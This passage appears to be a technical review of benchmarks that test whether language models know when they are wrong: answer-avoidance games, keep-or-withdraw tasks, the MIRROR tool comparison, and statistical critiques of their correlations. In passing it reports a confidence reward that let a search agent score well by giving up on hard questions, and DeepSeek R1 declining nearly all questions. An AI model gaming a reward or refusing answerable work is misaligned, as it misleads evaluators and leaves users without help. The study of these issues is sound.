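To judge an answer before giving it, a model might first need to anticipate what the answer will be. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests this ability. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The model is told that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and is asked for a different one. A model that can anticipate its earlier answer should be able to avoid it.

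Answers can also change merely because the prompt is different. As a neutral control, Ackerman told the model that its earlier response had been lost and asked it to choose again. If *c* is the share of answers that change, the score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{game}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}{1-c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

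Three simpler strategies could also raise the rate of change. The model might choose at random, pick an option that looks implausible, or make its choice noisier. Ackerman tested each on the multiple-choice questions, using models that return token probabilities.

| Rival strategy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | Better than random accuracy on questions the model first got wrong |
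| Choosing an implausible option | New answers are often the model's second choice at baseline |
| Adding noise | Entropy is no higher in the game than at baseline |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all three tests on both question sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without written reasoning, passed them only on GPQA. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it picked its earlier second choice 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on the factual questions, compared with 33% for a random pick among the three other options. Grok 3 also favoured its second choice, but its entropy rose, so added noise might explain its result. Ackerman notes that most models with higher entropy in the game did not show this increase under the neutral prompt, which differed by only a few words.

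A model could also pass all three tests by assuming that any AI system would have chosen the most obvious option, ruling that option out and taking the next best. It would then be using general knowledge about likely answers rather than anticipating its own. A useful control would be to tell the model that *another* system's answer was wrong. If the model avoided its own baseline answer just as often, the game would not be evidence of anything specific to that model.

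The models were also more likely to change an answer if they had been uncertain about it at baseline. If they could clearly foresee their answers, the ones they were sure of should have been the easiest to avoid. The pattern fits a weaker process, in which the instruction slightly lowers the probability of the top option and the answer changes only if another option was nearly as likely. Ackerman concludes that models must at least simulate their answers differently from people.

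The results may still show a limited form of the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, in models without special training for it. They don't show that a model knows whether the answer it foresees is right, because the model already learns from the prompt that the answer is wrong. The models that did best in this game also weren't the best at delegating, so Ackerman treats anticipating an answer and judging confidence as separate skills.

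### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which Cacioli published in April 2026, places the choice after the answer, as Kornell, Son and Terrace did with their monkeys. Its 524 questions cover six tasks, and Cacioli gave each question once to each of 20 models. In the five main tasks, the model answers, then chooses KEEP or WITHDRAW, and finally chooses whether to bet that it was right. The main measure is the *withdraw delta*:

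$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of +40 percentage points.

Cacioli sorts the models into three profiles. Eight models showed *selective sensitivity*, an average delta of at least +15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest at +39.4. Five showed *blanket confidence*, which generally means keeping at least 95% of answers, right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 97.1% and had a delta of −1.0. Only DeepSeek R1 showed *blanket withdrawal*, withdrawing 91% to 99% of its answers depending on the task. The other six models fit none of the profiles consistently. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and moving them by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

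The averages can depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's delta ranged from +8.3 points on the learning task to +93.0 on the executive task, which includes comparisons of numbers. The model answered 97.7% of the executive task's 88 questions correctly, so it got only two wrong. A delta of +93.0 is consistent with it withdrawing both of those answers and six of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its delta for that task would have been +43, and its average would have fallen from +39.4 to about +29. For R1, the delta can't be calculated on four of the five tasks because it gave no wrong answers on them.

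The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and withdraw delta, so the two are better described as unrelated. Cacioli instead describes their rankings as largely inverted, with more accurate models less able to pick out their errors. Model size had no consistent effect either. On the task designed to measure calibration, delta rose with size across three GPT-5.4 models, fell across three Qwen models and stayed flat across three Gemma models. Cacioli suggests that rewards related to confidence during RLHF might explain the difference, but says the data can't separate the effects of training and architecture.

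### How payoffs affect the choice

Whether a blanket policy is a mistake depends on the payoffs. The formula for the opt-out test gives these thresholds for answering.

| Choice | Skipping earns | Right answer earns | Wrong answer costs | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or pass (Ghosh and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Pass Game (Ackerman) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
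| Delegate Game (Ackerman) | The teammate's chance of being right | 1 | 0 | The teammate's chance |
| Answer or decline, sixth task (Cacioli) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Keep or withdraw (Cacioli) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Undefined |

Cacioli's sample questions give no reward or penalty for keeping or withdrawing an answer. A model that expects to be right nine times in ten might reasonably keep every answer, while another might interpret the question as a request to be careful.

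The sixth task does state payoffs, and the model chooses before it answers. It can answer directly for full credit if it is right, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of the questions. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the model can monitor its answers but not regulate its behaviour in advance, and also cites other such cases and a weak correlation of 0.17 between the two measures. But the model scored 0.91 on this task, so it must have been right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered. It had little to gain from hints, because a hint earns at most half a point and answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

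DeepSeek R1 is a clearer case of bad control. It declined 98.6% of these questions in exchange for a quarter of the credit, despite its accuracy on the other tasks. Cacioli suggests that its long written reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw as a rule. Written reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since the Qwen 80B model that reasons before answering kept nearly all of its answers.

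*MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks and found a similar gap between confidence and action. Most models produced usable calibration signals but did not act on them appropriately, and only one was both well calibrated and sensible in its bets. People tended to avoid losses, while the models were overconfident.

### What a difference score removes

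The withdraw delta corrects for a model's general caution or boldness, so neither can produce a positive score by itself. If a model withdraws 3% of all its answers at random, it withdraws 3% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones, so its delta is zero. A model that withdraws 97% at random also has a delta of zero.

But a bias can still change the score of a model that has information. Suppose a model's internal signal of confidence follows a bell curve for wrong answers and another for right answers, with the centres one standard deviation apart. If the model withdraws answers whose signal falls below a threshold halfway between the centres, it withdraws 69% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones, giving a delta of +38 points. If the threshold is two standard deviations lower, the rates fall to about 7% and 1%, and the delta is only +6. The model has the same information in both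 cases. If it were 90% accurate, it would keep about 99% of its answers with the lower threshold, and would appear to belong in the blanket confidence group.

In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in that group, gave 100% confidence on 11 of 12 factual questions and 95% on the other, although Oliveira's scoring marked only eight of its answers right. On a different set of 24 questions, with a scale from 1 to 10, its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80). That interval is wide, and both the questions and the scale changed. Even so, a flat response in one format doesn't prove that a model has no information about its errors.

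A difference score also doesn't remove the effect of a habit that varies by topic. The earlier model gets 90% of 50 geography questions right and 60% of 50 medical ones. If it keeps every geography answer and withdraws every medical one, it withdraws 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 30 of its 75 right ones. Its delta is 80% minus 40%, or +40 points, which is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's average, even though the delta within each subject is zero.

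Cacioli calculates the delta separately for each task and then averages the results, so a habit that applied equally to a whole task would not raise it. But the questions within a task vary. The social task runs from simple inferences about the meaning of new words to irony and nested false beliefs. A model that had learned to be careful with irony could get a positive delta on that task without examining any particular answer.

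### What the designs leave open

A uniform tendency to answer or delegate cannot fully explain the Delegate Game results, and the partial correlation controls for the listed difficulty cues, as far as those cues measure difficulty well. Response competition is another possible explanation, because in the original game the model chooses between writing an answer and writing the letter that delegates. It might write that letter because it only weakly favours any answer, without judging its own confidence. Ackerman therefore had some models write only their decision, then showed them the question again if they had chosen to answer, much like having a monkey decide before the memory test appears. The correlation with baseline entropy was weaker but generally remained.

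The game can't rule out training on particular kinds of question. Ackerman acknowledges this and replies that models from many developers succeed, and that they do just as well on obscure facts, which nobody is likely to have trained them on. But developers train on overlapping web text and often on ratings from other AI models, so their models could share habits. Models may also have learned to recognise obscurity. For example, a rule that songs' exact running times are hard to recall would apply to thousands of songs that never appeared in training. The controls for topic and answer type would remove only part of such a rule's effect.

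The Second Chance Game is less open to this objection, because training a model to hedge on some topics wouldn't teach it which option to avoid. However, the game concerns which answer a model will give, not whether that answer is right. It also doesn't control for what other AI systems would have answered.

In the battery, the choice comes after the answer, so response competition can't explain a positive delta. But the model can reread its answer and check it, as any competent outsider could, so a positive delta may reflect skill at the task, a learned habit with certain kinds of question, or self-knowledge. Uncaught errors don't settle the matter either. On six deceptive questions in the learning task, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, but kept and bet on all of them. They could have done this because they relied on signs of difficulty and the questions looked easy, or because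 they consulted their own confidence and the trick had convinced them.

To measure how much topic training can affect these statistics, testers could fine-tune a copy of an open model to be cautious about a few topics, without giving it any feedback on its own errors. They could then run the same choice test on the original and the copy. Any increase in the copy's partial correlation or withdraw delta would measure that effect. The Delegate Game would need a further check for trained tool habits, because handing a question to a teammate resembles calling a search engine.

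## Taking the tools away: the MIRROR comparison

When a model calls a calculator or a search engine, it may doubt its own answer, or it may have learned to call a tool whenever one is available. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, describes a clear case of the second. With tools available, an intermediate version of the model called one for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, for example searching Wikipedia for "hi". These calls didn't reflect information present in the model's activations, where a single direction separated new prompts that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.998.

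### Tool calls as a trained habit

Models that would benefit from web search equally often can differ greatly in how often they use it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 500 requests to describe something mentioned in real chat logs, and let each model decide when to search. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time, Qwen3-30B-A3B searched on 56% of the requests, and Mistral Small 3.1 never searched. The Qwen and Mistral models had the same average score without search (0.70), and in hindsight each would have done best by searching on 51% of the requests.

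The number of tool calls also depends little on whether a model can solve the problem alone. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) classed a school mathematics problem as simple for a model if at least half of its eight attempts without tools were right. Six models accessed through commercial interfaces, including GPT-5.2, averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 for each of the others.

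Zeng and colleagues trace part of this to the reward. If a right answer earns R and λ sets the weight of a tool's extra cost ΔC, a call pays when

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{tool})-P(\text{right}\mid\text{no tool})>\frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time without tools and 96% of the time with a calculator. If training rewards only right answers, λ is zero and the model should call the calculator every time, however confident it is. If a right answer earns one point and each call carries a penalty of 0.05 points, calling the calculator is a bad choice.

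Their experiments support this. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. After further training with a penalty for each call, it averaged 1.7 rounds on three mathematics tests, against 5.1 for the version without the penalty, and its accuracy was only about one point lower. Preference training can also change how often a model uses tools. Zeng and colleagues applied DPO to pairs of solutions in which the preferred one used fewer calls, and the number of rounds fell by 83% in a 32-billion-parameter model. A rule chose the preferred solutions, so this result doesn't show whether human raters prefer fewer calls.

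Some researchers nevertheless treat tool calls as self-assessment. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a task category headed "Do I know this?" To check whether tool calls reflect what a model knows, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defin​es need separately for each model. A model needs a tool for a question if it fails at least one of ten attempts without it. By this strict standard, four small models made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of TruthfulQA questions.

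We can calculate a difference score like the withdraw delta from their counts. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the arithmetic problems where it needed help and 45% of those where it didn't, a difference of 31 points. For Llama 3.2 3B the rates were 25% and 31%, a difference of -6 points. Cheng and colleagues then used a classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's activations to decide when to call the calculator, and the share of wrong decisions on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 42% to 9%. A model's activations can therefore contain information about whether it needs help that its tool calls don't reflect. That information need not be self-knowledge because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression itself.

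### How tools change stated confidence

Using tools can also change how sure a model says it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. One answered directly, one had a prompt that let it use a tool, and one had the tool and was trained with reinforcement learning to use it. They compared average stated confidence on the questions all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy didn't affect which questions counted.

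| Test | Tool | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers with search and less confident with code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat finding a page as finding the answer.

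This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Search was used only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of the question type. The trained versions also have different weights from the original model, so only the comparison between direct answers and prompted tool use keeps the weights the same. On Natural Questions, prompted tool use raised confidence by 0.022, and training added another 0.047. In mathematics, most of the fall in confidence came with prompted tool use. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it can show that confidence in them rose or fell, but not whether confidence became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

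Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to state better confidence, and one of their rewards shows how a good AUROC can mislead. The agent earned one point for a right answer, minus the squared distance between its stated confidence and the outcome. If its chance of being right is *p* and it reports *p* honestly, its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Trying a question with a 10% chance of success earns only 0.01 points on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the agent has almost no reason to try. On Natural Questions, the agent trained this way had an accuracy of 22% and an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 43% and 0.60 for an agent trained without a confidence reward. Part of the AUROC gain probably came from questions the agent had given up on. When Xuan and colleagues used a reward that always ranked right answers above wrong ones, accuracy was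 46% and AUROC was 0.70.

After a search, a model's stated confidence may reflect the pages it found rather than its own memory, which is another reason to test the model without tools.

### MIRROR's channels and payoffs

MIRROR, a benchmark that Wang published as a single-author preprint in April 2026, compares behaviour with and without tools on a larger scale. It covers 16 models from eight developers. Its 5,000 multiple-choice questions span eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. Language models wrote the questions, and Wang kept a question only if at least two of three checking models agreed on its answer. That rule tends to remove questions that are hard for AI systems in general, and when two checkers make the same error, their wrong answer is counted as correct.

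MIRROR measures a model's confidence through five channels, which pose the same questions with different prompts. In the wager channel, the model answers and bets from 1 to 10 points, which it wins if right and loses if wrong. The opt-out channel awards three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and awards one for skipping. In another channel, the model chooses between a hard question and an easy one. The tool channel offers a simulated calculator, web search, expert and review flag. The natural channel gives only the question, and Wang counts the hedges, caveats and words in the reply.

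| Channel | Payoff | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | Plus or minus the bet | Bet 10 if the chance of being right is above 50%, otherwise 1 |
| Opt-out | 3 if right, −1 if wrong, 1 for skipping | Skip if the chance is below 50% |
| Choice of difficulty | Hard: 5 or −3; easy: 1 or 0 | Take the hard question if its chance exceeds (3 + chance on the easy one)/8 |
| Simulated tools | None stated | Undefined |
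| Natural answer | None | Undefined |

The opt-out threshold follows from the formula for the animal tests. Answering earns 3*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than the one point for skipping only when *p* is above 0.5. In the tool channel, calling an expert neither adds nor subtracts points, so a model that does it every time makes no mistake under the stated rules.

The wager has a more serious problem. A bet of *b* points has an expected value of

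$$b\,p-b\,(1-p)=b\,(2p-1)$$

which rises with *b* whenever *p* is above 0.5 and falls whenever it is below. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 1.2 points from a bet of 6 and 2 points from a bet of 10. With a 95% chance it should also bet 10. A model that maximises its points therefore never places a middling bet except when its chance is exactly 50%, and its bets reveal only which side of 50% it thinks it is on.

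Wang acknowledges that this rule is not strictly proper, and also reports the Brier score and the logarithmic score. But applying a proper score afterwards can't turn the bets into probabilities, because the model placed them under the linear rule. MIRROR's calibration error treats a bet of 10 as 100% confidence, so a model that correctly bets 10 at a 60% chance looks overconfident by 40 points. After feedback on their answers, models hardly changed their bets in the related domain compared with an unrelated one, which Wang interprets as a failure to learn from experience. The linear rule may also explain this result, since a model that lowers its estimate from 90% to 70% should still bet 10.

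### What the MIRROR gap measures

Wang's main measure of self-knowledge doesn't use the size of the bets at all. For each domain *d* in the set *D*, the *MIRROR gap* takes the share of questions a model gets right in the wager channel and the share it gets right in the natural channel, and averages the absolute differences:

$$\text{Gap}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big|\text{Acc}_{\text{wager}}(d)-\text{Acc}_{\text{natural}}(d)\big|$$

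A model that gets 75% right when it bets and 60% right otherwise has a gap of 0.15 in that domain, and so does a model with the two figures reversed. If a model bets 10 on exactly the questions it gets right and 1 on the others, but is equally accurate in both channels, its gap is zero. The gap measures how much the prompt changes the answers, and it would be the same whatever the model bet. Because the gap can't be negative, chance differences between the two channels don't cancel out, so they raise the average even if the prompts have no effect.

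A control helps explain where the gap comes from. Wang gave three models a prompt laid out like the wager but asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet.

| Model | Natural answer | Confidence rating | Wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.0% | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 56.6% | 64.8% |

On average, the format raised accuracy by 4 points and the stakes raised it by another 10, so Wang attributes 28% of the difference to format and 72% to stakes. These percentages are imprecise, because accuracy with confidence ratings was measured on 200 questions and accuracy in the other two conditions on about 125 of those. If the split is right, stakes make these models answer better, perhaps because they take more care, but that isn't evidence that a model knows which of its answers are wrong.

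The channels that do record choices correlate weakly with one another. Wang ranked the questions by each channel's confidence signal and averaged the ten correlations between pairs of channels. Among eight models with enough data, this average ran from −0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.356 for DeepSeek R1, and was 0.11 or less in six. Some disagreement is reasonable because a model may want a calculator for a sum it would probably get right. But the wager and the opt-out have the same threshold, so a model that followed a single estimate of its chance of being right would bet high on the questions it chose to answer and low on those it skipped. The averages could hide good agreement between those two channels, but they are too low to treat all five as measures of one quantity, as were the correlations between formats for the small Qwen models.

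Wang nevertheless concludes that models have partial self-knowledge and fail to act on it. The main evidence is an experiment with two-part tasks, each part from a different domain. For each model, Wang marked the domains in which it was less accurate as weak, and counted how often it went ahead with a part from a weak domain and got it wrong, which was 60% of the time. Telling models their own scores left the rate at about 60%, and telling them to act on the scores lowered it to 51%. When an external rule determined whether the model went ahead, the rate fell to 14%.

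Much of that last drop follows from the definition, because the rule sends away parts from weak domains and the measure counts only those parts. A fairer measure is the share of all parts completed correctly, whether by the model or the helper. With a helper who is right half the time, the rule raised this share from 37% to 47%. Sending away the same number of parts at random would have raised it to about 44%, because the helper is right more often than the models. The remaining gain comes from an external record of each model's accuracy by domain. The unchanged rate after models saw their scores is more useful evidence of weak control, though it concerns outside information rather than self-knowledge.

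Wang also computes an index by taking the MIRROR gap and subtracting the share of weak-domain parts without a confident failure. The index was negative for 13 of the 16 models, which Wang takes to mean that they know better than they act. But a model that never failed confidently would have 1 subtracted from its gap and get the lowest score possible. DeepSeek V3 has the highest score, although it always went ahead in weak domains and failed every time. Wang calls the index a diagnostic summary rather than a validated measure, and this argument shouldn't rely on it.

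### Behaviour with and without tools

The two-part tasks come in three versions. In the autonomous condition (P1), the model works with tools available. In the checkpoint condition (P2), it decides at a set point how to proceed. In both, Wang records whether the model goes ahead, uses a tool or defers. The no-tool condition (P3) has no tools to call, so Wang instead counts the model's hedges, the steps it breaks the task into, and its tokens. Wang correlates the MIRROR gap with these behavioural signals in an appendix.

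| Condition | Correlation with the MIRROR gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with tools (P1) | −0.114 | 0.489 |
| Checkpoint decisions (P2) | −0.277 | 0.088 |
| No tools (P3) | −0.332 | 0.039 |

Only the no-tool correlation is significant at the 5% level. Wang suggests that RLHF may have given models surface habits of deference, which partly confound their decisions about tools but don't affect their underlying behaviour. On this reading, self-knowledge and behaviour are linked in all three conditions, but the habits obscure the link when the model has tools. Wang adds that the RLHF confound "is not fully eliminated" in the no-tool condition.

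The order of the coefficients fits this reading, but the checkpoint condition does not fit well. Models can also defer and use tools in that condition, yet the correlation is nearly as strong as without tools. The p-values also don't show that any of the three correlations differs from the others.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the no-tool condition removes the tools and also changes what is measured. Wang scores a decision when the model has tools, but features of the text when it doesn't. A correlation could be stronger in the no-tool condition because counts of words and hedges vary more finely than a choice among three actions, or because any model gives longer answers to harder tasks. To isolate the effect of tools, a tester would have to record the same choice in both conditions. MIRROR's opt-out channel already offers a choice without tools, with a known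 threshold, on the same questions as its tool channel. Comparing those two channels would be more informative than counting hedges.

Removing the tools rules out explanations based on a habit of calling them, confidence inflated by search results, or guesses about how reliable a tool is. But preference training also acts on hedging and length, so a learned habit of sounding careful about medical questions would appear with or without a search engine. The no-tool condition may even be more affected by such habits than the others, because its score depends directly on writing style.

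Another MIRROR experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Wang told models about a favourable or an unfavourable evaluator and compared the effect on their scores with that of neutral changes in difficulty. In nine of the 12 models with enough data, the evaluator's attitude had more than 1.2 times the effect of the neutral changes. This shows that social cues can move these scores when no tool is involved. Wang suggests that RLHF could reinforce this sensitivity to approval, but the experiment doesn't test where it came from.

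The MIRROR gap, the other variable in the correlations, has the weakness already described. It is a difference in accuracy between prompts, so a negative correlation means that the behavioural signals are weaker where the prompt changes accuracy more. Self-knowledge isn't the obvious explanation. For example, a model that writes short answers when nothing is at stake may gain more accuracy when a bet leads it to answer more carefully. It would then have a large gap and few hedges or steps, even without self-knowledge.

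Wang's preregistered test also found no evidence that the gap predicts behaviour. After controlling for accuracy, the gap's correlation with confident failure was −0.044 (p = 0.557), whereas accuracy alone had a correlation of −0.386 with failure. The appendix gives only simple correlations for the three conditions, so accuracy could also explain the no-tool result.

### What a comparison with pretrained models would add

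All 16 models are instruction-tuned, so none of these comparisons shows how a model behaves before post-training. The models went through different kinds of preference training, but they also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. A correlation across them therefore can't isolate the effect of preference training, whether or not the models have tools.

A direct test would give the same choices to the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model. MIRROR includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used pretrained versions from both families in their calibration tests. A pretrained model may not follow instructions about points, so both versions would need the same worked examples in the prompt. The tester could then compare the probability each version assigns to "SKIP" with the probability it assigns to an answer.

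Suppose the pretrained version skips 40% of the questions it would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right, and the post-trained version skips 15% and 5%. On the assumptions of signal detection theory, d′ for the skipping decision is about 0.6 in both cases, even though the difference score falls from 20 points to 10. Post-training would have made the model skip less often but left its ability to pick out its errors almost unchanged. A rise in d′ from near zero before post-training to 0.6 after it would provide the evidence that the preference view lacks, provided that versions from the stages in between showed that the change happened during preference training rather than supervised fine-tuning.

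An unchanged d′ would count against preference training as the source of the pattern, but it wouldn't establish self-knowledge. The test would still need an outside predictor to rule out the possibility that the model only knows which problems are hard in general.

The comparison should also test both versions with and without tools. If the post-trained version calls a tool more often than the pretrained one on questions that both answer equally reliably without help, the difference directly estimates how much post-training added to the habit of calling tools. The opt-out test without tools would show whether post-training also changed which questions the model tends to skip.

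## How much a weak or non-significant trend can show

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) bases its comparison of models with and without tools on three correlations, only one of which is statistically significant. Other claims about self-knowledge also depend on trends that are weak or just miss significance. How much such a trend can show depends largely on the number of independent observations behind it, which readers often have to work out for themselves.

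### What the r and p-values imply

Without tools, the correlation between the MIRROR gap and models' behaviour is −0.332, with a p-value of 0.039. This means that if the true correlation were zero, chance would produce one at least that far from zero in 3.9% of repeated studies. Wang gives no sample size, but we can work it out. The usual test turns a correlation *r* between *n* pairs of values into

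$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and derives the p-value from *t* and *n*. Only n = 39 reproduces all three p-values. The 39 points can't be models, because the study has only 16. They might be categories of question, since the question bank has 40 subcategories, but the paper doesn't say.

Once we know *n*, we can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The standard method applies Fisher's transformation,

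$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n−3), or one sixth for 39 points. For the no-tool condition, z is −0.345. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from −0.59 to −0.02. The intervals in the table are recalculations of this kind, not Wang's own figures.

| Condition | r | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with tools (P1) | −0.114 | 0.489 | −0.41 to +0.21 |
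| Checkpoint decisions (P2) | −0.277 | 0.088 | −0.54 to +0.04 |
| No tools (P3) | −0.332 | 0.039 | −0.59 to −0.02 |

The no-tool result is compatible with a gap that accounts for anywhere from practically none to a third of the variation in behaviour. The interval for the autonomous condition includes −0.332, the correlation observed without tools, so the data don't rule out an equally strong correlation with tools.

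### Testing the difference itself

Wang proposes that trained habits of deference obscure the relationship when tools are available. If so, the correlation should be stronger without tools, which can be tested directly by comparing the two coefficients. After Fisher's transformation, they differ by 0.231. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1/36 + 1/36), or 0.236. The difference is therefore about 1.0 standard error, and if the true correlations were equal, about a third of studies would find a difference at least this large (p ≈ 0.33).

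People often explain such a difference without testing it. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, reports seeing this mistake twice within a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a paper by a psychologist. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), by Gelman and Hal Stern, argues that even results with very different p-values, on opposite sides of the threshold, may not differ significantly from each other. This goes beyond the familiar complaint that any threshold is arbitrary.

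In *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, Gelman (2016) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which look like strong evidence and no evidence. They correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. In two independent experiments of equal precision, that gap of 1.5 would have a standard error of 1.4, so it could easily be noise. MIRROR's p-values of 0.039 and 0.489 correspond to about 2.1 and 0.7 standard errors, a slightly smaller gap than in Gelman's example.

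The test above is rough because the two correlations aren't independent. They share the same measure of the gap and probably the same 39 units, so an unusual sample would shift both in similar ways and some of the error would cancel. A test for dependent correlations allows for this but requires the correlation between the two behavioural measures, which the paper doesn't give. With Steiger's version of that test, the difference would reach the 5% level only if those measures correlated at about 0.76 or more. That seems unlikely, because one measure records decisions and the other records features of the text, and even MIRROR's five channels correlate only weakly.

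### How strong is a p-value of 0.039?

If all three true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 14% (1 − 0.95³). The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, the threshold becomes 0.0167, and a p-value of 0.039 is well above it.

Wang included the no-tool condition partly to control for the effects of RLHF, so a defender could argue that it deserves its own significance threshold. A test chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But the experiment's main outcomes are the rate of confident failure and how it changes between conditions, and this correlation appears only in an appendix. The trained-deference explanation also depends on all three results.

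The two non-significant correlations are also weak evidence, because the study had little power (the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size). With 39 points, a true correlation of 0.3 would be significant at the 5% level only about 46% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 85 points. If the true correlation had a strength of 0.3 in all three conditions and the tests were independent, all three would be significant in only about 10% of studies, and about three quarters of studies would find a mixture of significant and non-significant results. MIRROR found such a mixture, so tools aren't needed to explain the pattern.

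Low power also makes significant estimates too large. With 39 points, a correlation must be at least 0.316 in absolute value to be significant. If the true value were 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction would overstate it by more than half. MIRROR's −0.332 is barely past that minimum, so even if there is a relationship, the estimate is a poor guide to its size.

A p-value of 0.039 is also easy to misread as a 3.9% probability that there is no correlation. To get that probability we would need to know how likely the data are if there is a correlation, and how plausible one was beforehand. The Sellke-Bayarri-Berger bound avoids the first problem by taking the most favourable case from a broad class of alternatives. For p-values below about 0.37, the data can favour a correlation over no correlation by at most

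$$\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

For a p-value of 0.039, this limit is about 2.9 to 1. A reader who began with even odds should therefore still think there is at least a 26% chance that no correlation exists. A p-value of 0.005 would allow odds of up to 14 to 1. The real evidence may be weaker than these limits.

### Similar correlations with different p-values

Wang also reports a correlation of −0.123 (p = 0.099) in the autonomous condition between the MIRROR gap and the rate of confident failure on the tasks that all models share. The correlation with behavioural signals in the same condition is almost as strong, at −0.114, but its p-value is 0.489. The p-values differ because the −0.123 comes from many more data points, about 181 by the same calculation as before, which narrows its interval to between −0.26 and +0.02.

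A p-value depends on both the strength of a relationship and the amount of data, so we can't use it to rank relationships by strength. The checkpoint correlation of −0.277 is more than twice as strong as the correlation of −0.123, but their p-values are nearly the same. With about 255 points, a correlation of −0.123 would become significant but would still account for only 1.5% of the variation in confident failure.

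### Points that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each data point adds separate information. Five of MIRROR's 16 models are Llamas, which share a developer and probably much of their training data and methods. If Llamas in general hedge little and have a large gap, their results repeat one fact about the family. All the models also answered the same 297 fixed tasks, so an ambiguous task or a wrong answer key affects every model. An independent checking model flagged 54 of those tasks for manual review.

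To see how much this can matter, suppose that the 39 points form 13 groups of three, and that half the variation in both measures is between groups. For groups of *m* points, the variance of the estimated correlation increases by a factor of roughly

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y$$

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the shares of variation between groups. Here the factor is 1.5, so the 39 points contain about as much information as 26 independent ones. The p-value for the no-tool correlation rises from 0.039 to about 0.10. The groups are invented, but the dependence they represent doesn't have to be strong to remove the significance.

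The p-values also don't account for missing data. In the analysis of missing records, failed calls to the models make up 28% of the task components in this experiment, and Wang's checks suggest that the failures weren't random. The paper tests whether its main result holds under different assumptions about the missing answers, but reports no such test for these correlations.

### Noisy measures

Measurement error tends to hide a relationship. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that would recur if the researcher measured again. If two measures have reliabilities *R_x* and *R_y* and their errors are unrelated, then on average

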